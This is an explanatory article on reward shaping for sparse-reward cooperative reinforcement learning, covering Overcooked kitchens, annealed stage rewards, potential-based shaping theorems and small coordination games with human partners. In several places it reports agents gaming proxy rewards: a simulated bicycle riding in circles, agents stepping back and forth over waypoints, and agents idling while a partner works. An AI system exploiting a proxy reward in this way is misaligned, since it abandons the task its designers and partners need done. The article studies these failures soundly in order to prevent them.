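# Reward shaping and sparse rewards in cooperative tasks with human partners

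## The delayed reward, the stage reward and the human partner

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks its next action) to earn more reward. The method works best when rewards come often, but many tasks give only a sparse reward, which stays at zero for almost every step and arrives only after a long correct sequence of actions completes the job. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds smaller rewards during training for partial progress. Researchers first developed shaping for single learners, and it is harder to reason about when the learner has to finish the task with a person, who has their own habits and whom the designer cannot train.

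### The kitchen

The usual test bed is a cooking game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, reduced the video game Overcooked to onions, dishes and soups. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. At every time step, each cook moves one square up, down, left or right, does nothing, or interacts with whatever it faces. The team must put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, collect it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Both players then receive 20 points. No other event earns points, so these 20 points per soup are the task reward, the score that the team should maximise.

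Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to handle onions and the other to make deliveries, and a good team splits the work accordingly. Coordination Ring is a loop in which the cooks must travel between opposite corners without blocking each other. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the central counter is faster than walking them around it, which is not obvious to a newcomer. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports results on all five layouts.

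An untrained agent that presses buttons at random will rarely deliver a soup, because a delivery has five stages: first onion, second onion, third onion, soup into the dish, and dish to the serving area. If each stage succeeds by chance 20% of the time once the previous one has succeeded (an invented figure), the agent completes all five with probability 0.2⁵, or once in 3,125 episodes. At 400 time steps an episode, the first reward takes an average of 1.25 million steps to reach, and a single chance delivery teaches the agent very little. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports this difficulty in practice, as PPO, a standard training algorithm, could not learn Forced Coordination within a million steps on the soup reward alone.

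A partner can make these odds much worse. In Forced Coordination, an onion reaches the pot only if one cook sets it on the counter and the other picks it up. If two of the five stages also need a matching move from the partner, again with a 20% chance each, the odds fall to one in 78,125. In Cramped Room, either cook can do everything, so two random cooks have more chances at a soup than one. But they also get in each other's way, and if they fill a pot and then block each other until time runs out, they receive the same zero as two cooks who never moved. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) makes this point about Coordination Ring, where sparse feedback makes deadlocks and mistimed detours especially damaging.

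### Paying for the stages

A stage reward is an extra payment for an intermediate event. Carroll and colleagues rewarded three such events: placing an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while a soup is cooking, and picking up a soup with a dish. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) gives typical sizes, with 3 points for an onion event against 20 for a delivery. During training, agent *i* then receives at time *t*

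$$r_i^t = r_{\text{task}}^t + \eta_t \, r_{\text{stage},i}^t$$

where η is a weight that the designer controls. The gain in speed can be enormous. Take the random agent again and suppose, very generously, that it masters each stage the first time a reward arrives for it. It then needs about five episodes per stage, 25 in all, where the task reward alone needed 3,125 on average to produce one soup.

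The price is that the agent now has something to earn other than soup. At 3 points an onion, a cook who fills a pot and walks away has made 9 points without feeding anyone. Designers therefore anneal the stage reward, which means that they reduce η to zero in the course of training. In their self-play runs Carroll and colleagues lowered it along a straight line, reaching zero after 2.5 million time steps in four kitchens and 3.5 million in Coordination Ring. Halfway down that line a 3-point onion would be worth 1.5. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *CooT*, give a further reason for the practice: the stage rewards are absent when the agent goes to work, so an agent that still depends on them at the end of training can do much worse in use. (Potential-based shaping, a special form in which the extra reward tracks the change in a score for each state, comes with guarantees of its own.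 A flat payment per onion does not in general have that form.)

Annealing changes the agent's future rewards but does not erase what it has already learned. If the stage rewards led two cooks to a particular division of labour that also delivers plenty of soup, the task reward gives them little reason to abandon it once η reaches zero. This hardly matters for a single learner, since one efficient way of making soup is as good as another. It may matter a good deal when there are two cooks, because the other cook has to know the method too.

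The choice of stage rewards is also less innocent than it looks. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, write the total reward as

$$R(s,a) = \text{sparse}(s,a) + \sum_k w_k f_k$$

where each *f* is a feature, such as picking up a dish or standing near a pot, and each *w* is the weight a designer gives it. Nothing in the task fixes the weights. Two developers can agree completely that a soup is worth 20 points and still train their agents on different prices for onions. Powell and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars from several companies, which share the aim of reaching a destination and weigh speed against safety differently.

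### Whose soup was it?

When 20 points arrive at time step 60, the two cooks have taken 120 actions between them. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those actions, and which cook, earned the points. Delay makes this difficult because soup takes 20 steps to cook. The third onion went into the pot at least that long before the delivery, and everything the agent did while waiting is closer to the reward. With a partner, it is even harder to work out which cook earned the points, because both receive the same 20 points even if one made the soup alone while the other stood in a corner.

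Carroll and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained agents with a competent model of a human player. In most kitchens, the agents never learned to play well and left the human model to earn the reward alone. The training included stage rewards, which were evidently not enough to prevent this. They fixed the problem by first training each agent with copies of itself and then gradually bringing in the human model. They didn't have to do this in the Forced Coordination kitchen, because an agent that idles there earns nothing.

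With more than one learner, designers also have to decide who receives a stage reward. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), which uses a related cooking game called Burrito, the two agents split the delivery reward equally, but a stage reward goes only to the agent whose action caused the event. *NestRL* (2026) uses a version of Overcooked with several recipes and gives every agent half a point when one agent interacts with an object for the first time. Individual rewards link an agent's own action, such as adding an onion, directly to the reward, but they don't reward stepping out of a partner's way unless the designer listed that as an event. Shared rewards also reward help that leads to a listed event, but they reintroduce the free-rider problem, because an agent can be rewarded for its partner's work without contributing.

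### Copies, conventions and strangers

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, which are the easiest partners to obtain. In Coordination Ring, two copies never meet head-on if they both walk clockwise or both walk counterclockwise. Training settles on one of these directions depending on its random starting point. The direction is then a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to arrange the task, which works only if both partners follow it. Walking clockwise is the best response to a clockwise partner, meaning that it earns the most with that partner, and the same is true of walking counterclockwise with a counterclockwise partner. Since neither cook gains by turning round alone, both pairs are in a Nash equilibrium.

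Cross-play exposes the arbitrariness. It pairs an agent from one training run with an agent from another and averages the score over both ways of assigning the positions:

$$J_{XP}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(J(\pi_1^1,\pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1,\pi_1^2)\right)$$

Here *J* is the expected score, the lower index is the training run and the upper index is the position in the kitchen. The swap matters in a kitchen like Forced Coordination, where the two positions involve different jobs. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents by self-play in each kitchen and then tested them with each other. They repeated this with training episodes that began from states that had come up when different agents played together, although every agent still trained only with itself.

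| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Gap | Gap with the varied starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failure comes from unfamiliar situations and less of it from clashing conventions. An agent that has never seen a plate on the wrong counter, for example, may stop working. The results for Forced Coordination support this conclusion. It looks too strong for Coordination Ring, where three fifths of the gap remained after the change in training. Whatever the cause, a high score in self-play is weak evidence that an agent can work with anyone else.

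Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, named the missing ability zero-shot coordination, which means working well with an unfamiliar partner from the first game, without further training. In the kitchen, a cook would have to share the ring with a stranger from the first onion. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, because that maximises reward with a copy. Strangers who each pick among those nine match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, which looks slightly worse in training but is the only good option with a stranger. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives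 a traffic version, in which separately trained robots learn to swerve left or right and crash half the time when they meet.

Hu and colleagues treat cross-play as an easier substitute for tests with people. They reason that if an agent fails with a partner from another run of its own training method, it is unlikely to succeed with a human. Cross-play is a reasonable way to filter out such agents, but passing it is weaker evidence that an agent will work well with people, because its test partners normally learned from the same stage rewards as the agent.

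### What a person does differently

Carroll and colleagues use a small game tree to show why human mistakes do more harm in cooperation than in competition. The AI moves first, the human second, and both want the highest payoff. The AI goes left because it expects the human to choose the best continuation, worth 8 points. The human errs, and the AI gets 1, the worst outcome in the tree. ("Expects" can mean only that the agent's policy scores well if the partner acts that way, even if the agent has no view of its partner.) In the competitive tree, the AI plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent errs.

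In the kitchen, such a mistake is often sensible behaviour. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment when one pot of soup is ready and the other still needs an onion. The best joint plan is for the human to add the onion while the AI fetches a dish. But the human is standing near the dishes and seems about to take one. An agent that expects the human to play optimally keeps heading for a dish too, and nobody brings the onion.

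People also have preferences. Self-play agents in Asymmetric Advantages used only the top pot, while people used both, so an agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. A participant in the human study by Wang and colleagues complained that an agent was good at the game but "refused to adapt to my strategy". Researchers often model such preferences as a hidden reward, a reward function of the partner's that the other agent cannot see. In the CooT work, the hidden reward is a weighted sum of kitchen events, which is the same mathematical form as a stage reward.

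People also learn to work around an agent's faults. In Cramped Room, some self-play agents would take only one exact route to the serving area, even with a person in the way, and people worked this out and moved. Moving raises the team's score but hides the agent's fault from anyone who looks only at the score.

Human partners receive no stage rewards for handling onions. Wang and colleagues instructed participants to serve as many orders as they could, and showed them the score and the time left. A self-play partner, by contrast, received the same stage rewards as the agent. If those rewards made both copies rush to the onion dispenser, the agent has practised only with a partner that does the same.

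Because tests with people are slow, researchers often replace the person with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between pairs of people for each kitchen and split them into two sets. They used one set to build a human model for agents to train with and the other to build a proxy for testing those agents. Unlike a self-play partner, the proxy makes human-looking mistakes. But it does not learn during a game, and these imitation models played much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit than in the other kitchens. Carroll and colleagues found the same broad pattern with real users as with the proxy, but it was weaker, which they suspect is because people adapt.

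The game tree also shows how a stage reward can change the AI's choice. Let *q* be the probability that the human errs after the AI goes left, so that going left is worth 8 − 7*q* points on average. Suppose the AI could instead take a safe branch worth 5 points whatever the human does. Going left is then the better choice as long as *q* is below 3/7, about 43%. If the designer regards going left as progress and adds a stage reward of 2 points for it, the threshold for choosing it rises to 5/7, about 71%. With a human who errs half the time, the AI then goes left, which lowers its average score from 5 points to 4.5 but raises its average training reward from 5 to 6.5.

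Self-play would not reveal this problem, because a well-trained copy makes almost no mistakes, so *q* is close to zero and left is the better choice with or without the bonus. Annealing the bonus would not help by itself, since an agent that practises only with such copies still goes left after the bonus is gone. The agent would also have to keep practising with partners who make mistakes and keep trying the safe branch. The example is invented, so it cannot show how often this happens in real training, but it does show that the same bonus can be harmless with one partner and harmful with another.

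*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* credits stage rewards with helping an agent learn which subtasks a particular partner prefers. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), by contrast, a bonus for handing items over, which a single cook could not have earned, gave unstable results. In some runs the agents seemed to get stuck passing items back and forth without getting any closer to a soup, and in others they largely ignored the bonus.

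Do stage rewards that work for a single agent still work when half of the team is human? How does the choice of reward interact with the partner behaviour that the agent learns to rely on in training, and with a human partner's actual behaviour?

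## What the theorems guarantee for one learner and for several

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the standard example of a stage reward going wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and gave it extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward instead of reaching the goal. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that an agent cannot exploit one form of extra reward in this way. Their theorem covers a single learner, and later proofs extend it to several. Most of it also holds with a human partner, but it does not settle much of what determines whether the partnership works.

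### A reward that cancels out

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in that score:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s* is the state before the agent's action and *s′* is the state after it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and it must be the same γ that the learner uses.

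Suppose the agent passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. Its extra rewards, each discounted back to the start, add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses like a telescope. For an episode of *T* steps it leaves only the two ends:

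$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, the first term disappears. In a task that never ends, the term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In either case, the agent's total extra reward is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state.

This is true of every path, so it is also true of the average over the paths a policy might produce. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return from a given start state by the same constant. If one policy beats another by 12 points before shaping, it still does afterwards, and the best policy stays the best. An agent that rides a bicycle in circles gains nothing overall, because it loses as much reward riding away from the goal as it gains riding towards it.

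In the kitchen, if γ = 1 and Φ is 3 times the number of onions in the pot, the agent earns 3 points for each onion it adds, or 9 for three onions. Lifting the soup out empties the pot, so the potential falls from 9 to 0 and the agent loses 9 points. Delivering the soup then earns the usual 20, which brings the total to 20. The usual stage reward also gives 3 points per onion but never subtracts them, so the agent earns 29 for the same soup, and the theorem does not cover that stage reward.

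| Event | Flat 3 points per onion | Φ = 3 × onions in the pot | The same, with Φ = 12 for soup in a dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three onions go into the pot | +9 | +9 | +9 |
| A cook lifts the soup into a dish | 0 | −9 | +3 |
| A cook delivers the soup | +20 | +20 | +8 |
| Total | 29 | 20 | 20 |

The last column shows why the choice of potential still matters. With a potential that counts only onions, the agent loses 9 points when the team makes progress by moving soup into a dish, and a beginner that has never delivered a soup may learn to leave it in the pot. Giving soup in a dish a potential of 12 postpones the loss until delivery, when the 20-point reward outweighs it. The theorem guarantees that both potentials are safe but not that either helps learning, and the second is probably much easier to learn from.

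With γ = 0.99 instead of 1, the agent loses 0.09 points for every step that a full pot sits unchanged, since 0.99 × 9 − 9 = −0.09. If the episode stops after a fixed number of steps, a cook who fills a pot just before the end keeps the 9 points unless the potential drops to zero when time runs out. Bahrpeyma cites a 2017 result by Grześ that a nonzero final potential changes the solution the learner reaches, and adds that designers must explicitly set the final value to zero when a program learns the potential function.

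### Several learners

With several learners, there is usually no single best policy, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. The Nash equilibrium is the natural replacement. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged.

The proof reuses the telescoping sum. If every agent except one keeps its policy fixed, shaping lowers the remaining agent's return by the same Φ(*s*₀) whatever policy it tries. Its current policy is therefore a best response after shaping if and only if it was one before. This is true of each agent, so the shaped and unshaped games have exactly the same equilibria. The result holds however many agents receive the extra reward, so it covers tasks with a human partner, where the designer can shape only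 the AI's reward.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result in a different way, for games in which the players may have different rewards and different potentials. The proof therefore still applies when a human partner has a hidden reward, such as some private satisfaction from using the bottom pot, and the two cooks are no longer maximising the same thing.

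Lu and colleagues also proved a converse, which Devlin and Kudenko had not. If an extra reward does not have the potential form, adding it changes the equilibria of at least one game. To build such a game, they let one player choose between going straight to the final state and taking a detour through a middle state, while the other players' actions have no effect. The extra reward favours the detour by some amount Δ, which is always zero for potential-based shaping. When Δ is positive, Lu and colleagues attach a task reward of Δ/2 to the direct route. The player should then go straight under the task reward alone, but take the detour when the extra reward is added.

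Suppose, with invented numbers, that a few steps remain in a kitchen task, and the AI can either step out of its partner's way or drop an onion into a pot that can no longer become soup in time. Stepping aside raises the chance of a last delivery by 7.5 percentage points, which is worth 1.5 points on average. Under the task reward alone, the AI should step aside. If each onion also earns a flat 3 points, dropping the onion is better by 1.5 points. With the potential, the AI loses those 3 points when the episode ends, so stepping aside is better again. Lists of stage rewards tend to leave out small acts of help like this one.

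The converse shows only that no other form is safe in every game. A flat onion bonus therefore lacks a guarantee, but it may still be harmless in most kitchens, since 20 points for a soup outweigh 3 for an onion in most decisions.

The potential form also limits how rewards can be assigned to individual agents. Many cooking agents receive a stage reward only for events they caused. A potential that counts onions in the pot rewards the AI when the human adds an onion and penalizes the AI when the human lifts out the soup. To reward each cook only for its own onions and keep the guarantee, the designer would have to include in the state who added each onion.

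For an ideal potential, Lu and colleagues cite Ng and colleagues' suggestion to set Φ(*s*) to the value of the state, meaning the total reward that an agent can expect from there under the solution. The agent can then choose well by looking only one step ahead. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that computing this value requires a model of the task, so designers have to approximate it. A partner makes this harder, because the value of standing on one side of Coordination Ring depends on whether the partner walks clockwise or counterclockwise. A potential that approximates the value closely therefore has to assume a convention.

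### An initial opinion about each state

Devlin and Kudenko's other proof shows how a harmless reward can still influence the outcome. It concerns Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total future reward from taking each action in each state. After every step, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it just received plus its highest estimate for the next state. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a single learner, potential-based shaping is equivalent to leaving the reward unchanged and adding Φ(*s*) to the initial Q-values. Devlin and Kudenko extended this result to any number of learners.

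Suppose a cook with an onion stands at a pot containing two, so the potential is 6 now and will be 9 after the third onion. Let γ be 1 and let each update move the estimate halfway to its target. The shaped learner starts with all its estimates at 0, receives a shaping reward of 3 and raises its estimate to 1.5. The unshaped learner starts with estimates of 6 for this state and 9 for the next, receives no reward and raises its first estimate to 7.5. Both estimates rise by 1.5, so the gap between them stays at 6. This gap is the same for every action in that state, so both learners rank the actions identically. Any rule that picks actions by comparing Q-values with each other, such as usually taking the highest, will choose the same actions with the same probabilities for both learners.

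A potential is thus an initial estimate of how promising each state is. A single Q-learner that keeps exploring will eventually correct a wrong estimate, so a bad potential only slows its learning. With several learners, the initial estimate can determine the outcome, because what one agent tries early on determines what the others learn to respond to. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 1998 finding by Wellman and Hu that the joint policy reached by learning agents is very sensitive to their initial beliefs. In Devlin and Kudenko's own small coordination game, the choice of potential determined which equilibrium the agents reached.

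For example, suppose a designer's potential for Coordination Ring happens to assign slightly higher values to states along the clockwise route. Walking counterclockwise together is still an equilibrium, as the theorem guarantees, but every training run may now settle on clockwise. Agents from different runs would then score well in cross-play. The designer might conclude that they were ready for unfamiliar partners, but a person who prefers to walk counterclockwise would meet them head-on.

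The exact equivalence applies to a table of Q-values. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it holds for neural networks, which most cooking agents use, and reports a 2025 finding by Müller and Kudenko that adding a constant to every potential measurably changes how well shaping works in deep reinforcement learning. In the idealised theory, the constant makes no difference.

### Potentials that change during training

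So far the potentials have been fixed before training starts. A designer may want to revise them, for example because a program is gradually learning which kitchen states lead to soup. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that both guarantees survive if the reward uses the potential that each state had when the agent visited it:

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

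The sum collapses as before, because the agent loses on leaving a state exactly the potential it gained on arriving. The potentials never have to converge, though some researchers had previously believed that an agent could not settle on a policy before its reward function did. Shaping is no longer equivalent to setting initial Q-values, however, because initial values cannot reflect later changes in the potentials.

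This result bears directly on annealing. Suppose a designer uses a potential and multiplies it by a weight *w* that falls during training. Bahrpeyma points out that it matters where the weight goes. Multiplying the finished difference, as in

$$w_k\big(\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big)$$

does not preserve the guarantee. Weighting each potential separately does:

$$\gamma\, w_{k+1}\Phi(s') - w_k\Phi(s)$$

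As an exaggerated example, let γ be 1 and suppose three onions go into the pot when the weight is 1, which then falls to 0.5 while the soup cooks. Under the first formula, the agent earns 9 points for the onions and loses 4.5 when a cook lifts the soup, for a net gain of 4.5. Under the second formula, it also loses 4.5 as the weight falls, so its net gain is zero.

The mistake would hardly matter if the weight fell at a realistic speed. If it falls from 1 to 0 over 2.5 million time steps, as it did for the stage rewards in most of Carroll and colleagues' self-play runs, it changes by 0.00016 in an episode of 400 steps. The agent would then keep at most about 0.0014 points per full pot.

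The warning about stored experience is more serious. Many algorithms save past transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them for learning. Suppose the agent recorded adding three onions to a pot and lifting out the soup when the potential was 3 per onion, and the potential has since risen to 5. If the program uses the new potential for the state the agent enters but the old one for the state it leaves, the three onions add 5, 7 and 9 points, a total of 21. Lifting the soup still subtracts only 9. The agent then learns that it can gain 12 points by filling and emptying a pot, and the guarantee no longer holds. Recomputing both potentials at 5 per onion adds 15 points for the onions and subtracts 15 for the lift. Bahrpeyma regards this as sound at any given moment but notes that the learner faces a series of different problems as the potential changes, and the theorem does not establish how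 well it will cope with them.

The theory also doesn't match how people often design rewards, which is to try several stage rewards and keep the one that produces the most soup. In a comparison of 21 adaptive shaping methods, Bahrpeyma found none that both used measured performance to choose the extra reward and preserved the best policy exactly. The two could be combined, for instance by tuning only the potential and keeping the potential-based form of the reward.

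### Rewards that keep the order of outcomes

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) offers a different guarantee for rewards that a program learns by itself. During training, ARMS replaces the task reward with a learned one. The guarantee requires both rewards to rank every pair of complete histories in the same order, but the margin between two histories can be any size under the learned reward.

The proof again holds every agent's policy fixed except one. If nothing is random, each of the remaining agent's policies leads to exactly one history, so choosing the best policy means choosing the best history. Two rewards that rank the histories identically therefore give the same best responses. If this holds for every agent and every set of partners, the two rewards also give the same Nash equilibria.

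The guarantee depends on the condition "no chance involved". In the earlier game tree, suppose the human errs half the time. Going left gives 8 points or 1, an average of 4.5, so the safe branch worth 5 is better. If the 8 becomes 20, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but going left now averages 10.5 and is the better choice. Abboud and Gal assume an environment without randomness, and their proof also needs partners whose actions follow with certainty from what they have seen, which is not true of people. Potential-based shaping still works when chance is involved, because subtracting the same constant from every outcome also subtracts it from every average.

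In practice, ARMS only approximates its condition. It alternates between training the agents and training the reward. To train the reward, it compares pairs of recorded 16-step segments and penalises the learned reward when it ranks them differently from the task reward. Abboud and Gal tested it on a 20 × 20 grid in which 8, 16 or 32 agents had to keep reaching new destinations without blocking each other. The agents earned a small reward for each waypoint on their route, but in the main experiments they received the accumulated reward only every 20 steps.

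With one of the two training algorithms, 16 agents collected a total reward of 2,156 using ARMS, compared with 1,307 using a potential based on distance and 1,213 without shaping. In later runs with more exploration, Abboud and Gal tested the agents on 50 new maps. The agents averaged 1.96 collisions per time step with ARMS, 2.96 with the potential and 2.88 without shaping.

The reward totals are much less impressive given how few destinations the agents reached. At the low exploration setting used for those totals, the 16 agents together reached about 0.002 destinations per time step, or about one every two episodes of 256 steps. Many had learned to step back and forth over a waypoint to collect its reward repeatedly, like the circling bicycle. Raising the exploration setting from 0.023 to 0.35 increased the rate to 0.031, or about eight destinations per episode. Abboud and Gal report this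 measure only for ARMS, so it is unclear how far the other methods had the same problem. But the flaw was already in the waypoint reward, and a learned reward that keeps the order of outcomes will also keep such a flaw. All the agents shared a single policy, so the experiment does not test how they would work with a stranger.

### A person as the partner

Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an agent may treat another player, such as a human partner, as part of its environment if that player follows a fixed rule, but not if that player is learning at the same time.

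A partner can follow a fixed rule and still respond to what the learner does. Garrido-Merchán's example is tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best in a single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A tit-for-tat player repeats the opponent's last move, so playing against one is a single-agent problem with two states, one in which the partner is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. With a discount factor of 0.6, the best response, found with an ordinary single-agent method, is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. This earns a total of 7.81 points, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating.

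The kitchen equivalent is a person who always goes to whichever pot the AI did not use last. This person adapts to the AI, but by a fixed rule. Once the state includes the AI's last pot, the AI faces a single-agent problem and the original theorem applies. Potential-based shaping therefore preserves the AI's best response to this person, even if the person makes random mistakes or has odd preferences, because the telescoping sum holds for every path a game can take, whoever caused it. A flat bonus does not have this guarantee and can make dropping a useless onion more rewarding than stepping aside.

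Human partners who learn are a harder case. In principle, a person who learns can be treated as following a fixed rule that depends on earlier games. If the AI's task is to do well over ten games with the same person, shaping changes each game's total by a constant and doesn't change the ranking of ten-game policies. But an AI is normally trained to maximise its score in one game, with a partner whose way of playing doesn't depend on earlier games. That training doesn't reward accepting a worse first game so that the person can learn the AI's habits. This limitation comes from the training setup rather than the extra reward, so no choice of potential will remove it.

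The larger problem is that the theorem is about how to respond to a given partner, and the AI usually trains with someone else. Write BR(π) for the set of best responses to a partner with policy π under the task reward, and BR_F(π) for the same set once the AI also receives a potential-based reward. For every fixed π,

$$BR_F(\pi) = BR(\pi)$$

In self-play, π is a copy of the agent. Shaping does not change the best response to a counterclockwise human, but if the copy walks clockwise, the agent has never searched for that response.

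Stage rewards can also affect the AI through its simulated partners. Suppose a designer trains a set of partners with a generous flat bonus for onions, freezes them and then trains the AI with them on the task reward alone. The partners rush to the onions, so the AI learns to fetch dishes and wait. The AI's own reward is sound, and its policy may be a best response to these partners. But the policy relies on behavior that the onion bonus created, so when the AI works with a person who also likes to fetch dishes, nobody brings the onions.

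If the partners were trained with potential-based shaping instead, any equilibrium they reached would also be an equilibrium of the real task. The choice of potential could still affect which equilibrium they reached.

Finally, these theorems concern the best policy, and training often stops before finding it. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, but it does not determine how much a learner will improve in a limited time or where it will get stuck. Bahrpeyma makes the same point about potentials that change over time. Designers add stage rewards to sparse cooperative tasks because the agent would not otherwise find a good policy in the time available. The reward then influences which mediocre policy the agent has when training ends, and two policies that score equally well when paired with copies of themselves may behave very differently with a person.

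### What annealing repairs

Most cooking agents use flat bonuses that are reduced to zero during training, which restores the original objective. Once the bonus is gone, a useless onion earns nothing, and near the end of the game the AI does better by stepping aside. If the agents keep learning and reach an equilibrium, it will be an equilibrium of the task reward, whatever bonuses they received earlier, just as it would be with potential-based shaping.

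The agents still have to discover that the objective has changed. An agent that has dropped onions in the last few steps of thousands of games will learn to step aside instead only if it still occasionally tries it. Exploration often declines during training, so the bonus may disappear when the agent has almost stopped trying alternatives. A designer can check this by continuing to train at zero bonus and seeing whether the agent's behaviour still changes.

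Annealing the shaping reward cannot undo the agents' choice of equilibrium, whether a flat bonus or a potential led them to it. The designer would have to train the agents with different partners, because more training with the same ones only reinforces that choice.

Annealing the AI's reward also doesn't change partners that have already finished training. If a designer saved copies of the simulated partners while the onion bonus was still high, those copies keep rushing to the onions even after the AI's own bonus has reached zero.

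## Single-agent rewards tested in small games and grid worlds

In small games, researchers can calculate exactly when a stage reward harms a partnership. Training also takes little compute, so they can repeat a run a hundred times and count how often the agents settle on each outcome.

### Pass or work alone

Suppose two cooks each choose between passing items over the counter and working alone. A cook who leaves onions for a partner who never collects them has mostly wasted the trip, so the team scores badly when the two choose differently.

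| Team score | Partner passes | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes | 10 | 2 |
| AI works alone | 2 | 6 |

Both passing and both working alone are Nash equilibria. If the partner passes with probability *q*, the AI's two options give the team an average of

$$\text{pass: } 10q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 8q \qquad \text{work alone: } 2q + 6(1-q) = 6 - 4q$$

so passing is better whenever *q* is above 1/3.

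Now suppose the designer first developed the agent in a kitchen with a single cook. Passing is pointless there, and carrying an onion all the way to the pot is progress, so the designer gives the agent 3 points for carrying it and keeps this reward when a partner is added. Working alone is now worth 9 − 4*q* to the AI, and passing is better only when *q* is above 7/12, about 58%. With a partner who passes 45% of the time, the AI works alone, because that earns it 7.2 points in training and passing earns 5.6. The team's real score drops from 5.6 to 4.2.

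Both equilibria remain. With a partner who always passes, the AI earns 10 for passing and only 5 for working alone, so a designer who tests it with such a partner will find nothing wrong. A bonus of *b* points moves the threshold to (4 + *b*)/12, and joint passing stops being an equilibrium only when *b* exceeds 8. With a less predictable partner, a much smaller bonus can lower the task score, but the AI never gives up more task points than it gains from the bonus, which here is 3 points a round.

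That ceiling assumes the partner's habits stay the same. A person who notices that the AI always works alone does better by working alone too, which earns 6 points instead of 2. Then *q* falls towards zero and the team settles on 6 when it could have had 10. Removing the bonus at that stage changes nothing, because *q* is below 1/3.

Rewarding the action that looks cooperative is no safer in general. A bonus of 3 for passing lowers the threshold to 1/12, so the AI keeps passing to a partner who passes only one time in five. The team then averages 3.6 points, compared with 5.2 if the AI worked alone.

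### A helpful potential and a misleading one

Devlin and Kudenko ran a similar game alongside their 2011 proof that potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 points and a state in which both agents must pick *a* or *b*. They earn 10 points if their letters match and lose 10 if they don't. The three equilibria are the safe route, both agents picking *a*, and both picking *b*.

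Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated each condition 100 times. The helpful potential assigned 5 to the starting state, 10 to the state where the agents pick letters, 15 to a match and zero to every other state. The misleading potential moved the 15 from the match to the mismatch. In another condition, the agents received fixed rewards of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the starting state, the letter-picking state and the mismatch, respectively.

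| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match, 72% of the time |
| Helpful potential | To match, 100% of the time |
| Misleading potential | To take the safe route |
| Flat payments | To mismatch |

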